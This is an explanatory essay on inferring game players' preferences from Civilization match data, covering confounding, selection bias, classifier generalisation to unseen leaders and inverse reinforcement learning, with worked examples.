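Statisticians have a formula for what happens when an analysis leaves out a preference that matters. Suppose an indicator depends on two weights, with true effects $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and a researcher fits a line using only the first. On average, the estimated effect of the first weight will be

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_1, w_2)}{\text{Var}(w_1)}$$

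where $\delta$ is how much the second weight changes in the data when the first goes up by 1. The term $\beta_2\delta$ is the omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if the second weight has no effect on the indicator or is unrelated to the first.

From Louis XIV to Mansa Musa, the gold weight rises by 5 and the culture weight falls by 5, so $\delta$ is −1. In the invented gold formula, the apparent effect of the gold weight would be 20 − 12 = 8 gold per point, less than half the true effect of 20. If each point of culture brought in 25 gold instead of 12, the apparent effect would be −5, and a real preference for gold would look like a dislike of it.

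The same bias can make a comparison look better than it is. Alexander founded cities slightly faster than Hatshepsut, by 0.0018 a turn, and Machado and colleagues counted this as a success for inferring growth. Alexander's growth weight is higher by 2, but his aggression is also higher by 2 and his military weight by 5, while his culture weight is lower by 5 and his religion weight by 2. The gap per point of growth is therefore

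$$0.0009 \approx \beta_{\text{growth}} + \beta_{\text{aggression}} + 2.5\,\beta_{\text{military}} - 2.5\,\beta_{\text{culture}} - \beta_{\text{religion}}$$

This is one equation with five unknowns. It holds if growth accounts for the whole gap, but also if growth has no effect and Alexander conquers more cities. Traits that aren't preferences would add more terms. For example, GameSpot lists Alexander as Aggressive, a trait that gives many of his soldiers a free promotion.

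Hatshepsut's lead in culture has the same problem. She has a culture weight of 5 and a religion weight of 2, and Machado and colleagues list religious buildings among the sources of culture, along with palaces, educational buildings and wonders. *Civ Illustrated #1 (Know Your Enemy)*, a players' guide, works through a decision in which both weights count. The technology Aesthetics has a culture flavor of 8 and a religion flavor of 2, so Hatshepsut's weights add 5 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 44 to its value, but they add nothing to the value of Mathematics, which has neither flavor. Most of the 44 comes from culture, but an observer who saw her research Aesthetics couldn't tell that from the choice. A leader interested only in science might have chosen it too, since it also has a science flavor of 6.

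Alexander's interest in war probably widens the gap, because his cities build armies when they could be building temples. His low culture may be due as much to his military weight as to his lack of interest in culture. Hatshepsut's religion, her traits and Alexander's armies all push the comparison in the direction the researchers expected, which may partly explain why culture worked so well as an indicator.

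Comparing Hatshepsut with Louis XIV would help measure some of this. Both are Creative, with a culture weight of 5 and an aggression of 3. If Hatshepsut still produced much more culture, the difference would have to come mainly from her religion weight, his military weight of 2, or their other traits. Machado and colleagues suggested that future work compare leaders with the same preferences.

### Won and lost matches

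The researchers suspected that mixing victories and defeats was obscuring the preferences, so they fitted separate lines to the matches each leader won and the matches it lost. They took the cube root of gold held before fitting a single line. The table gives the slopes, and those for cities cover only the first 200 turns.

| Indicator | Leader with the preference | Leader without it | Won, with | Won, without | Lost, with | Lost, without |
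|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold held, cube root | Mansa Musa | Louis XIV | 0.0093 | 0.0128 | 0.0108 | 0.0087 |
| Gold per turn | Mansa Musa | Louis XIV | 0.484 | 0.469 | 0.233 | 0.287 |
| Cities | Alexander | Hatshepsut | 0.0343 | 0.0350 | 0.0309 | 0.0281 |
| Culture per turn, fourth root | Hatshepsut | Alexander | 0.0111 | 0.0102 | 0.0085 | 0.0086 |
| Culture, fifth root | Hatshepsut | Alexander | 0.0210 | 0.0195 | 0.0176 | 0.0171 |

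Only total culture ranks the leaders the same way in both halves of the table. The reversal for culture per turn is tiny and could be due to chance. Hatshepsut's line starts higher, so she still gains more culture than Alexander in the matches she loses.

The reversal for gold is larger. Louis XIV's treasury grows faster than Mansa Musa's when the leaders win, but more slowly when they lose. Yet in won matches Mansa Musa's income grows slightly faster than Louis XIV's, so he must be spending more of it. The lines for gold held account for only 60 to 82 per cent of the variation, so they are a rough guide to direction and not much use for estimating amounts.

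Machado and colleagues attribute Louis XIV's faster growth in won matches to his culture weight, because culture expands his territory and brings in resources. This could explain why he gets rich without caring about gold. But he has the same culture weight in the matches he loses, so that weight doesn't explain why the order reverses.

Selecting matches by their result can produce such reversals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader who expands quickly gets eight cities and one who expands slowly gets six. Alexander expands quickly in 30 of his 40 matches and Hatshepsut in 20 of hers, so he averages 7.5 cities and she averages 7. Alexander's army lets him win fairly often even when he expands slowly, whereas Hatshepsut rarely wins unless she expands quickly:

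| Leader | Fast, won | Fast, lost | Slow, won | Slow, lost | Average cities, won | Average cities, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 18 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Hatshepsut | 16 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

Hatshepsut has more cities than Alexander in the won matches, because these exclude nearly all the matches in which she expanded slowly. In the lost matches, Alexander's lead is about twice as large as it is overall. If he had expanded quickly in only 20 of his matches, with the same chances of winning, the two leaders would have the same overall average. Selecting only the won matches would still produce a difference, with averages of 7.8 cities for her and 7.2 for him.

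The real city slopes fit this pattern. Machado and colleagues found that the leaders' slopes overlapped in won matches and differed clearly only in lost ones. They suggest that Hatshepsut is more likely to win when she expands more, and that Alexander keeps trying to expand even when he is doing badly. This is plausible, but the same slopes could also arise because Alexander's larger army wins him more cities.

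Pooling all the matches avoids this selection, but the averages still depend on how often each leader won. Comparing the lines for gold per turn suggests that Louis XIV won slightly more than half of his matches and Mansa Musa slightly fewer than half, and both leaders earn much more when they win. If each had won exactly half, their fitted incomes at turn 300 would both be about 95 gold, instead of 96 for Louis XIV and 91 for Mansa Musa. Louis XIV's higher income at that point therefore seems to come mostly from winning more often, and an observer could easily mistake it for a stronger interest in money.

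### Tokugawa's missing science

Two causes can also cancel each other out, as Tokugawa's science weight of 5 and his refusal to trade may do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each point of science weight brings a leader two extra technologies by a certain turn, and trading brings ten. Tokugawa gets ten from research and none from trade. A leader with no interest in science who trades freely gets ten from trade. Both have the same number of technologies, though their science weights are at opposite ends of the range in den Teuling's data.

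Adding more preferences to the analysis wouldn't fix this, because the seven don't include the refusal to trade. The data also include no leader who likes science and trades normally. If the designers gave Tokugawa his high weight to make up for his isolation, that choice is why the preference and its confounder occur together.

Tokugawa's choices of what to research would reveal more than his total. With the flavor values in *Civ Illustrated #1*, his weights add 52 to the value of Mathematics and 30 to Aesthetics, while Hatshepsut's add more to Aesthetics. Refusing to trade doesn't change those sums. According to the guide, however, flavors may affect only about a third of technology choices, so an observer would need to see many choices.

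### When one indicator is enough

A single indicator works best when little apart from the preference affects it. Machado and colleagues found that preferences were harder to characterize the more they interacted with one another. Culture was a good indicator because only buildings produce it. But a single source isn't enough if leaders use it for different reasons. A religious leader builds temples too, so culture separates Hatshepsut from Alexander much better than it would separate her from someone who cares only about religion.

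The quantity used as an indicator should also be of little use to players who want something else. Gold fails this test, and so does growth, because every civilization has to invest in it to some extent, as Spronck and den Teuling note. Culture does better because players can't spend it, though it still expands borders and can win the game. A player who keeps building temples when their borders are secure and they have no chance of a cultural victory gives much stronger evidence of liking culture than one who builds them while a neighbour is pressing on the border.

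Timing also matters, because leaders play much the same way in the opening whatever they want, and later the results of earlier wars affect almost everything. Machado and colleagues concluded that it is best to classify players as early as possible, and they questioned whether Spronck and den Teuling needed to drop as many as 100 opening turns. The number of cities is most useful while there is still free land. After turn 220, a straight line accounts for only 71 per cent of the variation in Alexander's average and 56 per cent in Hatshepsut's, and in the matches they lose, both leaders' city counts fall towards the end. If the first 100 turns are uninformative, that leaves about 120 turns in which founding cities could reveal an interest in growth.

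## Combining many indicators in a classifier

Two leaders who each have 160 gold may differ in how many cities they have, how fast their culture grows and how their armies compare with the opponent's. To use all of this information at once, Spronck and den Teuling trained a supervised classifier, a program that learns from examples with known answers to predict the answers for new ones. Each example was one turn of one match, and the answer was a weight in the leader's file.

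### From one number to about 130

The numbers that go into a classifier are called features. Here they were the 25 basic indicators and the more than 100 that den Teuling derived from them. For example, if a leader has seven cities, its opponent has five, and the leader had six some turns ago, the record can include a level of 7, a difference of 2 and a trend of 1.

Differences get rid of some confounders. Suppose a player's gold is $m + aw$, where $m$ is what the map offers both players, $w$ is the player's gold weight and $a$ is the effect of that weight. Subtracting the opponent's gold gives

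$$(m + a w_1) - (m + a w_2) = a(w_1 - w_2)$$

Comparing a player with the opponent removes the effect of the map's richness, but the result then also depends on the opponent's preference. Napoleon, who has a gold weight of 2, will seem to value gold highly against Tokugawa (weight 0) and to care little about it against Mansa Musa (weight 5).

In its simplest form, a classifier multiplies each feature $z_j$ by a coefficient $a_j$ and adds up the results:

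$$g(z) = c + \sum_j a_j z_j$$

If $g$ is positive, the answer is that the leader has the preference, and if it is negative, that it doesn't. Spronck and den Teuling set the coefficients with sequential minimal optimization, an algorithm for training a support vector machine. It looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups of turns:

$$\min_{a,\,c,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(a\cdot z_i + c) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

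Here $y_i$ is 1 for a turn by a leader with the preference and −1 for any other turn. A smaller $\lVert a\rVert$ means a wider gap, $\xi_i$ measures how far turn $i$ falls on the wrong side of its edge of the gap, and $C$ sets the penalty for doing so. The researchers trained seven such classifiers, one for each preference.

Nobody has to work out beforehand how each weight affects each indicator. The drawback is that the algorithm uses any difference between the two groups of turns, even if the preference didn't produce it.

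### New matches between the same leaders

The first test used ten new matches per leader, a total of 17,939 turns. The score to beat was the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Leaders with no culture weight played 11,828 of those turns, so always answering "0" for culture is right 65.93 per cent of the time.

None of the seven models did worse than its baseline. Five (aggression, culture, gold, military and religion) did much better, while the growth and science models did only slightly better. Spronck and den Teuling attribute these small gains to the leaders' low growth weights, none of which is above 2, and to Tokugawa's poor record in science.

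Another of their tests suggests a further explanation. They trained a classifier to identify the leader instead of the leader's weights. It identified Alexander and Mansa Musa well, but it often confused Hatshepsut with Louis XIV, and often mistook Napoleon for Alexander and Tokugawa for either of those two. Alexander is the only one of the six with a growth weight, so the growth model only has to distinguish him from the others, though it will often mistake Napoleon for him. The science model has to identify Tokugawa, which is hard. Confusing Hatshepsut with Louis XIV doesn't make the culture model less accurate, because both have a culture weight of 5.

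A model can do all this without learning what an interest in growth or culture looks like. Suppose someone labelled each leader by whether its name starts with a letter from A to M. Alexander, Hatshepsut, Louis XIV and Mansa Musa would be in one group, and Napoleon and Tokugawa in the other. A classifier that recognises leaders could predict this label from gold, cities and soldiers, even in new matches. There are 31 ways to divide six leaders into two groups, and a classifier that recognised all six perfectly would predict the correct group for each leader in all 31.

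The leader's identity is therefore a confounder. Each leader also has its own traits, special-purpose code and dozens of other settings, which stay the same in a new match. Testing a model on new leaders is the only way to tell whether it has learned anything about the preference itself.

### Six leaders the models had not seen

Spronck and den Teuling also ran that test. They chose six other leaders whose weights stayed within the values in the training set, and recorded ten matches for each, for a total of 16,330 turns. All seven models scored below the baseline.

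| Preference | Cyrus | Montezuma | Peter | Saladin | Victoria | Washington | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 (three leaders) |
| Culture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (all six) |
| Gold | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 (four) |
| Growth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 (four) |
| Military | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 (four) |
| Religion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (five) |
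| Science | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (five) |

The test is harsher than it looks because no leader in this group has any culture weight. The baseline of always answering "0" therefore makes no errors, and a single mistake puts the culture model below it. The baseline also uses the most common answer in the test set, which nobody could have known in advance.

Even so, the models did badly. For culture, gold, religion and science, the most common answer among the original six leaders was also 0. Repeating that answer without looking at the new matches would have equalled the baseline on all four, so the models did worse than a guess that used no evidence from those matches. Growth differs because only one of the original six leaders had a growth weight, compared with four of the new ones, so a model that had learned to answer "0" most of the time was bound to fail.

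Spronck and den Teuling also ran the leader-naming classifier on the new leaders. It mostly classified Washington as Mansa Musa, and it found similarities to Napoleon in Cyrus, Peter and Saladin. They think this makes sense, because Washington and Mansa Musa both play peacefully and focus on the economy, and Cyrus, Peter and Saladin are the aggressive leaders of the group. The weights don't fit this description very well. Washington has a gold weight of 0 and a military weight of 5, Montezuma is the most aggressive of the six, and Saladin is no more aggressive than Victoria.

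Mansa Musa's weights match only two of Washington's seven, the zeros for culture and science. Napoleon's match five of Cyrus's, four of Saladin's and three of Peter's.

A more serious problem in the table involves three leaders with nearly identical settings. Alexander, Cyrus and Washington have the same six flavors, with growth at 2, military at 5 and the rest at zero. Only their aggression differs, at 5, 4 and 3 respectively. Yet the classifier labelled Alexander correctly, Cyrus as Napoleon and Washington as Mansa Musa. Either a point or two of aggression greatly changes how a leader plays, or settings outside the seven numbers do. The second seems more likely, because much of each leader's style comes from special-purpose code. If so, more matches between the same leaders would not have helped.

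### Preferences as present or absent

Machado returned to the problem in his master's thesis. Instead of predicting exact weights, he asked a yes-or-no question, whether a leader has a given preference at all. He compared four learning algorithms. One was a support vector machine again. AdaBoost adds up many simple rules, and each new rule concentrates on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. JRip produces a list of if-then rules that a person can read. Naive Bayes multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent:

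$$P(\text{present} \mid z) \propto P(\text{present}) \prod_j P(z_j \mid \text{present})$$

Naive Bayes's assumption that features are conditionally independent fits these logs poorly, because the number of cities, its recent increase and the lead over the opponent largely repeat one another. If ten features all repeat one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, naive Bayes combines them into a ratio of $1.4^{10}$, or about 29.

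The new labels make the task easier only for the gold and military flavors, because culture, growth, religion and science already had only two values each among the original six leaders.

Two features from the end of the match raised accuracy for military and religion to 100 per cent on new matches by known leaders. Hatshepsut and Mansa Musa are the only two of the six leaders with a religious preference and the only two without a military one, so the same 6,337 test turns were labelled both "has religion" and "has no military". The perfect score therefore can't show which of the two preferences the classifier detected, if either. Features from the end of a match also can't be used to infer a player's preferences while the match is still going on.

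The new leaders break the pattern. Saladin has both preferences, while Peter and Victoria have neither. Suppose a classifier has learned military and religion as opposites, and let $p$ be the share of turns played by Cyrus, Montezuma and Washington, who have a military weight but no religion weight. On those turns both of its answers can be right. On the others exactly one is right. The two accuracies therefore add up to at most

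$$2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$$

If Saladin's share of the turns is $s$, always answering "military" is right on a fraction $p + s$ of the turns, and always answering "no religion" is right on a fraction $1 - s$. These baselines also add up to $1 + p$, so the classifier can't beat one without falling below the other, however well it recognises leaders.

None of Machado's four methods beat the majority-class baseline on the new leaders, although several did better than the 2010 models. No method could have beaten the baseline for culture, because it was already 100 per cent accurate.

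Results for the culture preference were also disappointing on the known leaders. Accuracy ranged from 67 to 79 per cent against a baseline of 67, so the worst method only matched the baseline and the best removed about a third of its errors. The averaged curves clearly separated Hatshepsut from Alexander on this preference, but a classifier has a harder task because it has to judge individual turns instead of averages over 40 matches, and to separate two leaders from four others instead of one from one.

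The turn number can also matter more than the leader. On the fitted lines, Hatshepsut reaches a culture total of 20,300 around turn 264 and Alexander at turn 300, so an observer can't tell from the total alone which of them is playing. Adding the turn number helps, but total culture rises roughly with the fifth power of time, and a simple weighted sum of the total and the turn number can't follow that curve.

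### Human players

In the 2010 study, a newcomer to the game played two matches, totalling 656 turns, and an experienced player played four, totalling 509. For the newcomer, every model scored below the baseline. For the experienced player, accuracy was 92 per cent on culture against a baseline of 51, and 81 per cent on gold against 56. Accuracy on growth, military and religion was about equal to the baseline. Spronck and den Teuling had asked the experienced player to keep to one focus throughout each match, as a computer leader does, and they concluded that the models can work for people who play that way.

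The veteran's figures are impressive for a player the models had never seen, but they rest on only four matches. If the player kept to one focus per match, the correct answer for culture is the same on every turn of a match. Answering yes or no by one coin toss per match would get all four right one time in 16. The matches were also unusually short, averaging about 227 turns with the 100 dropped turns included, which is fewer than the shortest match in the training set.

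For preferences with more than two values, 60 to 80 per cent of the classifier's mistakes on human players landed on a neighbouring value, such as 2 instead of 5. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging, but random mistakes would often do the same. With the values 0, 2 and 5, a mistake about a 2 always lands on a neighbour, and a random mistake about a 0 or a 5 does so half the time. If the three values are equally common, two-thirds of random mistakes will land on a neighbouring value.

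Machado tested his classifiers on seven volunteers, with mixed results. Some were right more than 60 per cent of the time for most preferences. That is modest for a yes-or-no question, since random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time and always giving the more common answer usually does better than that.

When a classifier disagrees with a person's label, it is hard to know which is wrong. *Predicting Personas Using Mechanic Frequencies and Game State Traces* (Green, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of label for players of MiniDungeons 2, a small dungeon game. Before playing, each person rated nine statements about rushing to the exit, killing monsters and collecting treasure. The researchers first gave a player a label if their average rating for it was above the middle of the scale, but people rated themselves so highly that more than 70 per cent of the recorded games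 got all three labels. They then compared each player's ratings with the average for all participants, so a player's label depended partly on who else took part.

For the other kind of label, they wrote three artificial players: a runner, a monster killer and a treasure collector. For each move a person made, they calculated what each artificial player would have done in the same position. A person who chose the same move as the runner more than half the time got the label "runner". Classifiers could predict these labels accurately from the record of play, but in the words of the paper they "utterly fail" to predict how people described themselves.

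Green and colleagues take this as a point in favour of computed labels. But the computed label is a summary of a person's moves, so we learn little about what the person wanted by predicting it from those moves. The questionnaire may also have covered the wrong thing. Its statements were about how people generally play this kind of game, and every game a person played got the same label, even if one level was full of treasure and another was full of monsters. Den Teuling's method was better in this respect, because his players commented on the matches they had played.

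Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Asking*, raise the more basic objection that if researchers study behaviour because people's accounts of themselves are unreliable, using those accounts to check the results is circular. A mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, and even when they match, both may be wrong in the same way.

### What the researchers proposed

Spronck and den Teuling suggested modelling play styles instead of exact preference values. Their classifiers were fairly good at this, since the leaders they confused tended to play alike. Knowing the style may be enough for a game that adapts to its player, but it doesn't establish the player's preferences. For example, Washington may well play like Mansa Musa, but it would be wrong to conclude from his style that he has a high gold weight.

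The researchers also proposed training on leaders with more extreme weights, because preferences with high values in the training set seemed easier to predict. A leader with one flavor at 10 and the others at zero should show that preference more strongly. But with only one such leader per flavor, the classifier could again predict the preference just by recognising the leader. A better training set would include several leaders for each preference who differ in everything else. The researchers could then test the classifier on each leader after training it on all the others. This test isn't possible for growth or science in den Teuling's training set, because removing Alexander or Tokugawa removes the only example.

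*Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas, 2025) gives some support to Machado and colleagues' case for keeping the opening turns. The researchers grouped 13 computer players of MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game for AI research, using only the opening part of each match. The groups matched the players' identities fairly well. However, the openings of these programs may vary more than those of Civilization leaders, which share most of their code.

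### Generalisation in later work

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish three easily confused tests of models that predict people's chess moves. New positions from familiar players test whether a model has merely memorised examples. New players test whether it has learned something about players in general, and later games by the same person test whether a model of that person stays accurate. The 2010 results were good for new matches by familiar leaders and bad for new leaders.

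Chess researchers have made some progress with new players. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) first learns the styles of a set of prototype players. For a new player, it starts from the prototypes whose moves are most similar, then adjusts to the player's own moves. The Civilization classifier that misidentified Washington as Mansa Musa did not make this adjustment. Luo and colleagues report that 800 positions, or about 20 games, are enough to raise the accuracy of predicting an individual's moves from about 51.4 to 53.2 per cent. This is a small gain in predicting actions, and the method does not require the numbers that represent a player to correspond to anything the player wants.

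The same applies to *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025), which represents each player's style as a list of numbers that stays consistent across different samples of that player's games. Averaging the lists of two chess players produces an artificial player whose style falls between theirs. Consistency is necessary for measuring a preference but not sufficient, as Tokugawa's consistent refusal to trade shows.

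Other studies also report problems with generalisation. *UBCL* (2025), which concerns artificial players with adjustable styles, notes that models trained to copy human play need many demonstrations and struggle with behaviour missing from them. Green and colleagues found that classifiers trained on their artificial players failed when applied to human players. Luo and colleagues also describe a test in which AI models that process images and text were used to judge players' engagement in nine shooting games. The models often failed to beat the majority-class baseline for the game.

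Lu and colleagues dealt with the identity problem by writing their own scripted players for a shooting game, with four adjustable traits: dodging, collecting, aggression and skill at using special abilities. Each trait is a number from 0 to 1 that controls a separate part of the program. Before using a trait, they varied it over six levels and checked that its indicator changed steadily while the indicators for the other traits stayed the same. Civilization's flavors would probably fail this check, since its culture and religion flavors both lead to temples.

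The researchers then trained a statistical model on 210 sessions and tested it on 90 others. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true traits, where 1 would mean ranking all the players correctly. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, reached 0.70 using written records of the sessions and a library of solved examples. The researchers removed from the library any session with the same combination of traits as the test session, so the language model couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar player. Estimates were least accurate for collecting, with a correlation of 0.43, but this rose to 0.92 on a level with more items to collect.

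These results show that a classifier can recover preferences when the training players vary enough and each trait has its own effect on behaviour, but not that it would work on people. Lu and colleagues point out that their statistical model needs labelled players from the same population as the test players, and real people's traits don't come with labels. In a pilot with 12 people, they built one level from each person's behaviour and another from a questionnaire. All 12 got higher ability ratings on the behaviour-based level than on their initial level, but the ratings came from the language model and measured how well people played, not what they wanted.

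In the MicroRTS study, Yu Xia and colleagues also compared kinds of data. They let an algorithm group the records without labels, then measured how well the groups matched the computer players' names on a map that wasn't in the training data. The score is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. With 13 groups, records of the game's states alone scored 0.585, and records of both states and actions scored 0.715. They warn that a name "is not a play style label". MixedBot, for instance, ended up in the same group as Tiamat because Tiamat is one of the programs it uses to choose its moves. The researchers think the states did worse partly because they describe both players at once, whereas the actions belong to only one.

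## Inferring reward weights from actions

An observer who has a log of actions and knows the rules can tell what a player chose and what else the player could have chosen. End-of-turn totals don't record those alternatives. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses them to find rewards under which each choice was at least as good as the other options then available. The choice between a temple and a barracks was a one-step example. Inferring rewards over a whole game is harder because much of an action's value lies in what it makes possible later.

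### Actions and their consequences

IRL usually treats the game as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the game got there. The model also has a reward for each state and a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which reduces a reward $n$ turns away to $\gamma^n$ of its full amount. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about 35 per cent of its full amount, and one point on every turn of an endless game is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

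The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. The action-value function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ and then returns to its policy:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The action-value function lets IRL account for gold as a means to something else. Suppose a player who wants only culture saves up for five turns to buy a cathedral. If the observer's model of the game is right, saving has a high action value on those turns even under a reward function that gives no weight to gold.

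### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards are compatible with a policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose the observer knows what the agent does in every state, and calls that choice $a_1$ whatever it happens to be. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

$R$ is a column listing the reward of every state. $P_{a_1}$ is a square table whose rows give the probabilities of each next state if the agent makes its usual choice, and $P_a$ is the same table for the alternative. $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse is a compact way of adding up the future:

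$$(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R = R + \gamma P_{a_1}R + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 R + \dots = V$$

The condition requires that, in every state, the usual choice leads to states whose average value is at least as high as that of the states the alternative leads to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the definition of an optimal action. The present reward $R(s)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels, leaving only the values of the states that follow.

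Suppose a player can switch between war and peace at will, and always makes peace and keeps it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, peace is worth $10r_{\text{peace}}$, and one turn of war followed by peace is worth $r_{\text{war}} + 9r_{\text{peace}}$. The condition reduces to $r_{\text{peace}} \ge r_{\text{war}}$, so the player likes peace at least as much as war, but we can't tell from this behaviour by how much.

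A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because all behaviour is then equally good. So Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that real behaviour is imperfect, so there may be no single reward function that makes it both optimal and clearly better than every alternative.

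### Rewards made of features

Strategy games have too many states for each to have its own reward. Even Wender's simplified city-placement task had far too many. *STARDATA* (2017), which introduced a large collection of StarCraft games, suggests IRL as one use for them but calls it difficult, because the sets of states and actions are huge and players see only part of the map.

The usual remedy is to assume that reward is a weighted sum of a few features:

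$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s) \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\psi_i(s,a)$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in state $s$, such as the culture earned that turn, and $\psi_i(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of that feature after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The observer now only has to estimate a handful of weights, which represent the agent's preferences.

These weights look like the flavors in a Civilization leader file, but the game applies flavors without calculating how much culture or gold an option will produce. IRL might therefore predict a leader's choices well but infer weights that don't match the file.

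Some uses of IRL don't need the true weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an algorithm that learns to perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, though it may never recover that function. This is enough for training a system to fly a helicopter, but not for inferring the expert's preferences.

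### Better actions are more likely

Players make mistakes, and a strict rule that every choice must be the best would let one slip rule out the correct weights. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assumed instead that an action becomes exponentially more likely as its value rises:

$$P(a \mid s, w) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q(s,b)}}$$

The sum runs over the actions available in the state. The number α expresses the observer's confidence that the player will choose well. When α is zero, the player chooses at random, and as α grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The likelihood of a log under a set of weights is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible reward function, so the observer can see how uncertain the answer is. In tests on randomly generated decision problems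 with 10 to 1,000 states, this method came considerably closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the same exponential rule to whole paths through a problem instead of single actions:

$$P(\text{path} \mid w) \propto e^{\,\sum_{s \in \text{path}} w \cdot f(s)}$$

The two rules differ when a driver has three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Ramachandran and Amir's rule splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The path rule gives each route a third.

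Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, describing routes with 22 features such as road type and number of left turns. The path model's predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action model and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences mattered more here than the choice between the two formulas. By 2022, a later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, had become the most popular formulation (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

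### A game of three turns

In an invented game, a player can save gold, found a city or build a temple on each turn. Saving brings in 10 gold at once. An ordinary temple produces 1 culture a turn for the rest of a long game, which is worth 10 culture with a discount factor γ of 0.9. An ordinary city is worth 10 points of growth, discounted in the same way. On turn 1, an unusually good city site is available, worth 20 points. On turn 2, a marble quarry is available that would double the value of a temple, but a rival will take it on the next turn.

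| Turn | Save (gold) | Found a city (growth) | Build a temple (culture) | Player's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | City |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Save |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Temple |

The player's action on one turn doesn't affect the options on the next, so the rest of the game adds the same amount to all three action values and cancels out.

Now compare two hypotheses. A player who prefers gold has weights of 2 for gold, 1 for growth and 1 for culture. One who prefers culture has weights of 1, 1 and 2. Let α be 0.1. On turn 2, the first player values saving at 20, a city at 10 and the temple at 20, and so saves with probability

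$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{2}} \approx 0.42$$

The second values the same options at 10, 10 and 40, and saves with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^1+e^4) \approx 0.045$.

| Turn | Choice | Probability if the player prefers gold | Probability if the player prefers culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| 2 | Save | 0.422 | 0.045 |
| 3 | Temple | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| All three | | 0.038 | 0.011 |

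The log is 3.4 times as likely if the player prefers gold as under the other hypothesis. An observer who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the probability that the player prefers gold at 77 per cent.

If there had been no marble on turn 2, the temple would have been worth only 10. The probabilities of saving would then be 0.576 and 0.212, and the whole log would have a likelihood of 0.052 under both hypotheses, so it wouldn't favour either one. Yet the player would have made the same choices and finished with the same 10 gold, city and temple. All the evidence for a love of gold therefore came from the marble raising the value of a temple that the player didn't build.

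An observer who sees only the final gold stock loses most of this evidence. Even if they know about the marble, they see only the 10 gold and must add up the probabilities of all logs with exactly one turn of saving. The total is 0.40 for a player who prefers gold and 0.32 for one who prefers culture. This ratio of about 1.26 raises the probability that the player prefers gold from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent.

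The example also shows a problem with the strict condition. For saving to be best on turn 2, the gold weight must be at least twice the culture weight. For the temple to be best on turn 3, the culture weight must be at least as high as the gold weight. Once the city choices are included, only all-zero weights satisfy every requirement. The exponential rule avoids this problem, but the strength of its conclusion depends on α. If α were 0.2, the same three choices would favour gold by about 26 to 1.

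An observer who knew α and saw each turn repeated many times could calculate the weights directly. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) gives the equations for two-player games. The logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities equals α times the difference in their values. On turn 3, the player who prefers gold saves about 2.7 times as often as they build a temple. The logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the gold weight must be 1 higher than the culture weight. On turn 2 they do both equally often, so the gold weight must be twice the culture weight. Together, these conditions give a gold weight of 2 and a culture weight of 1.

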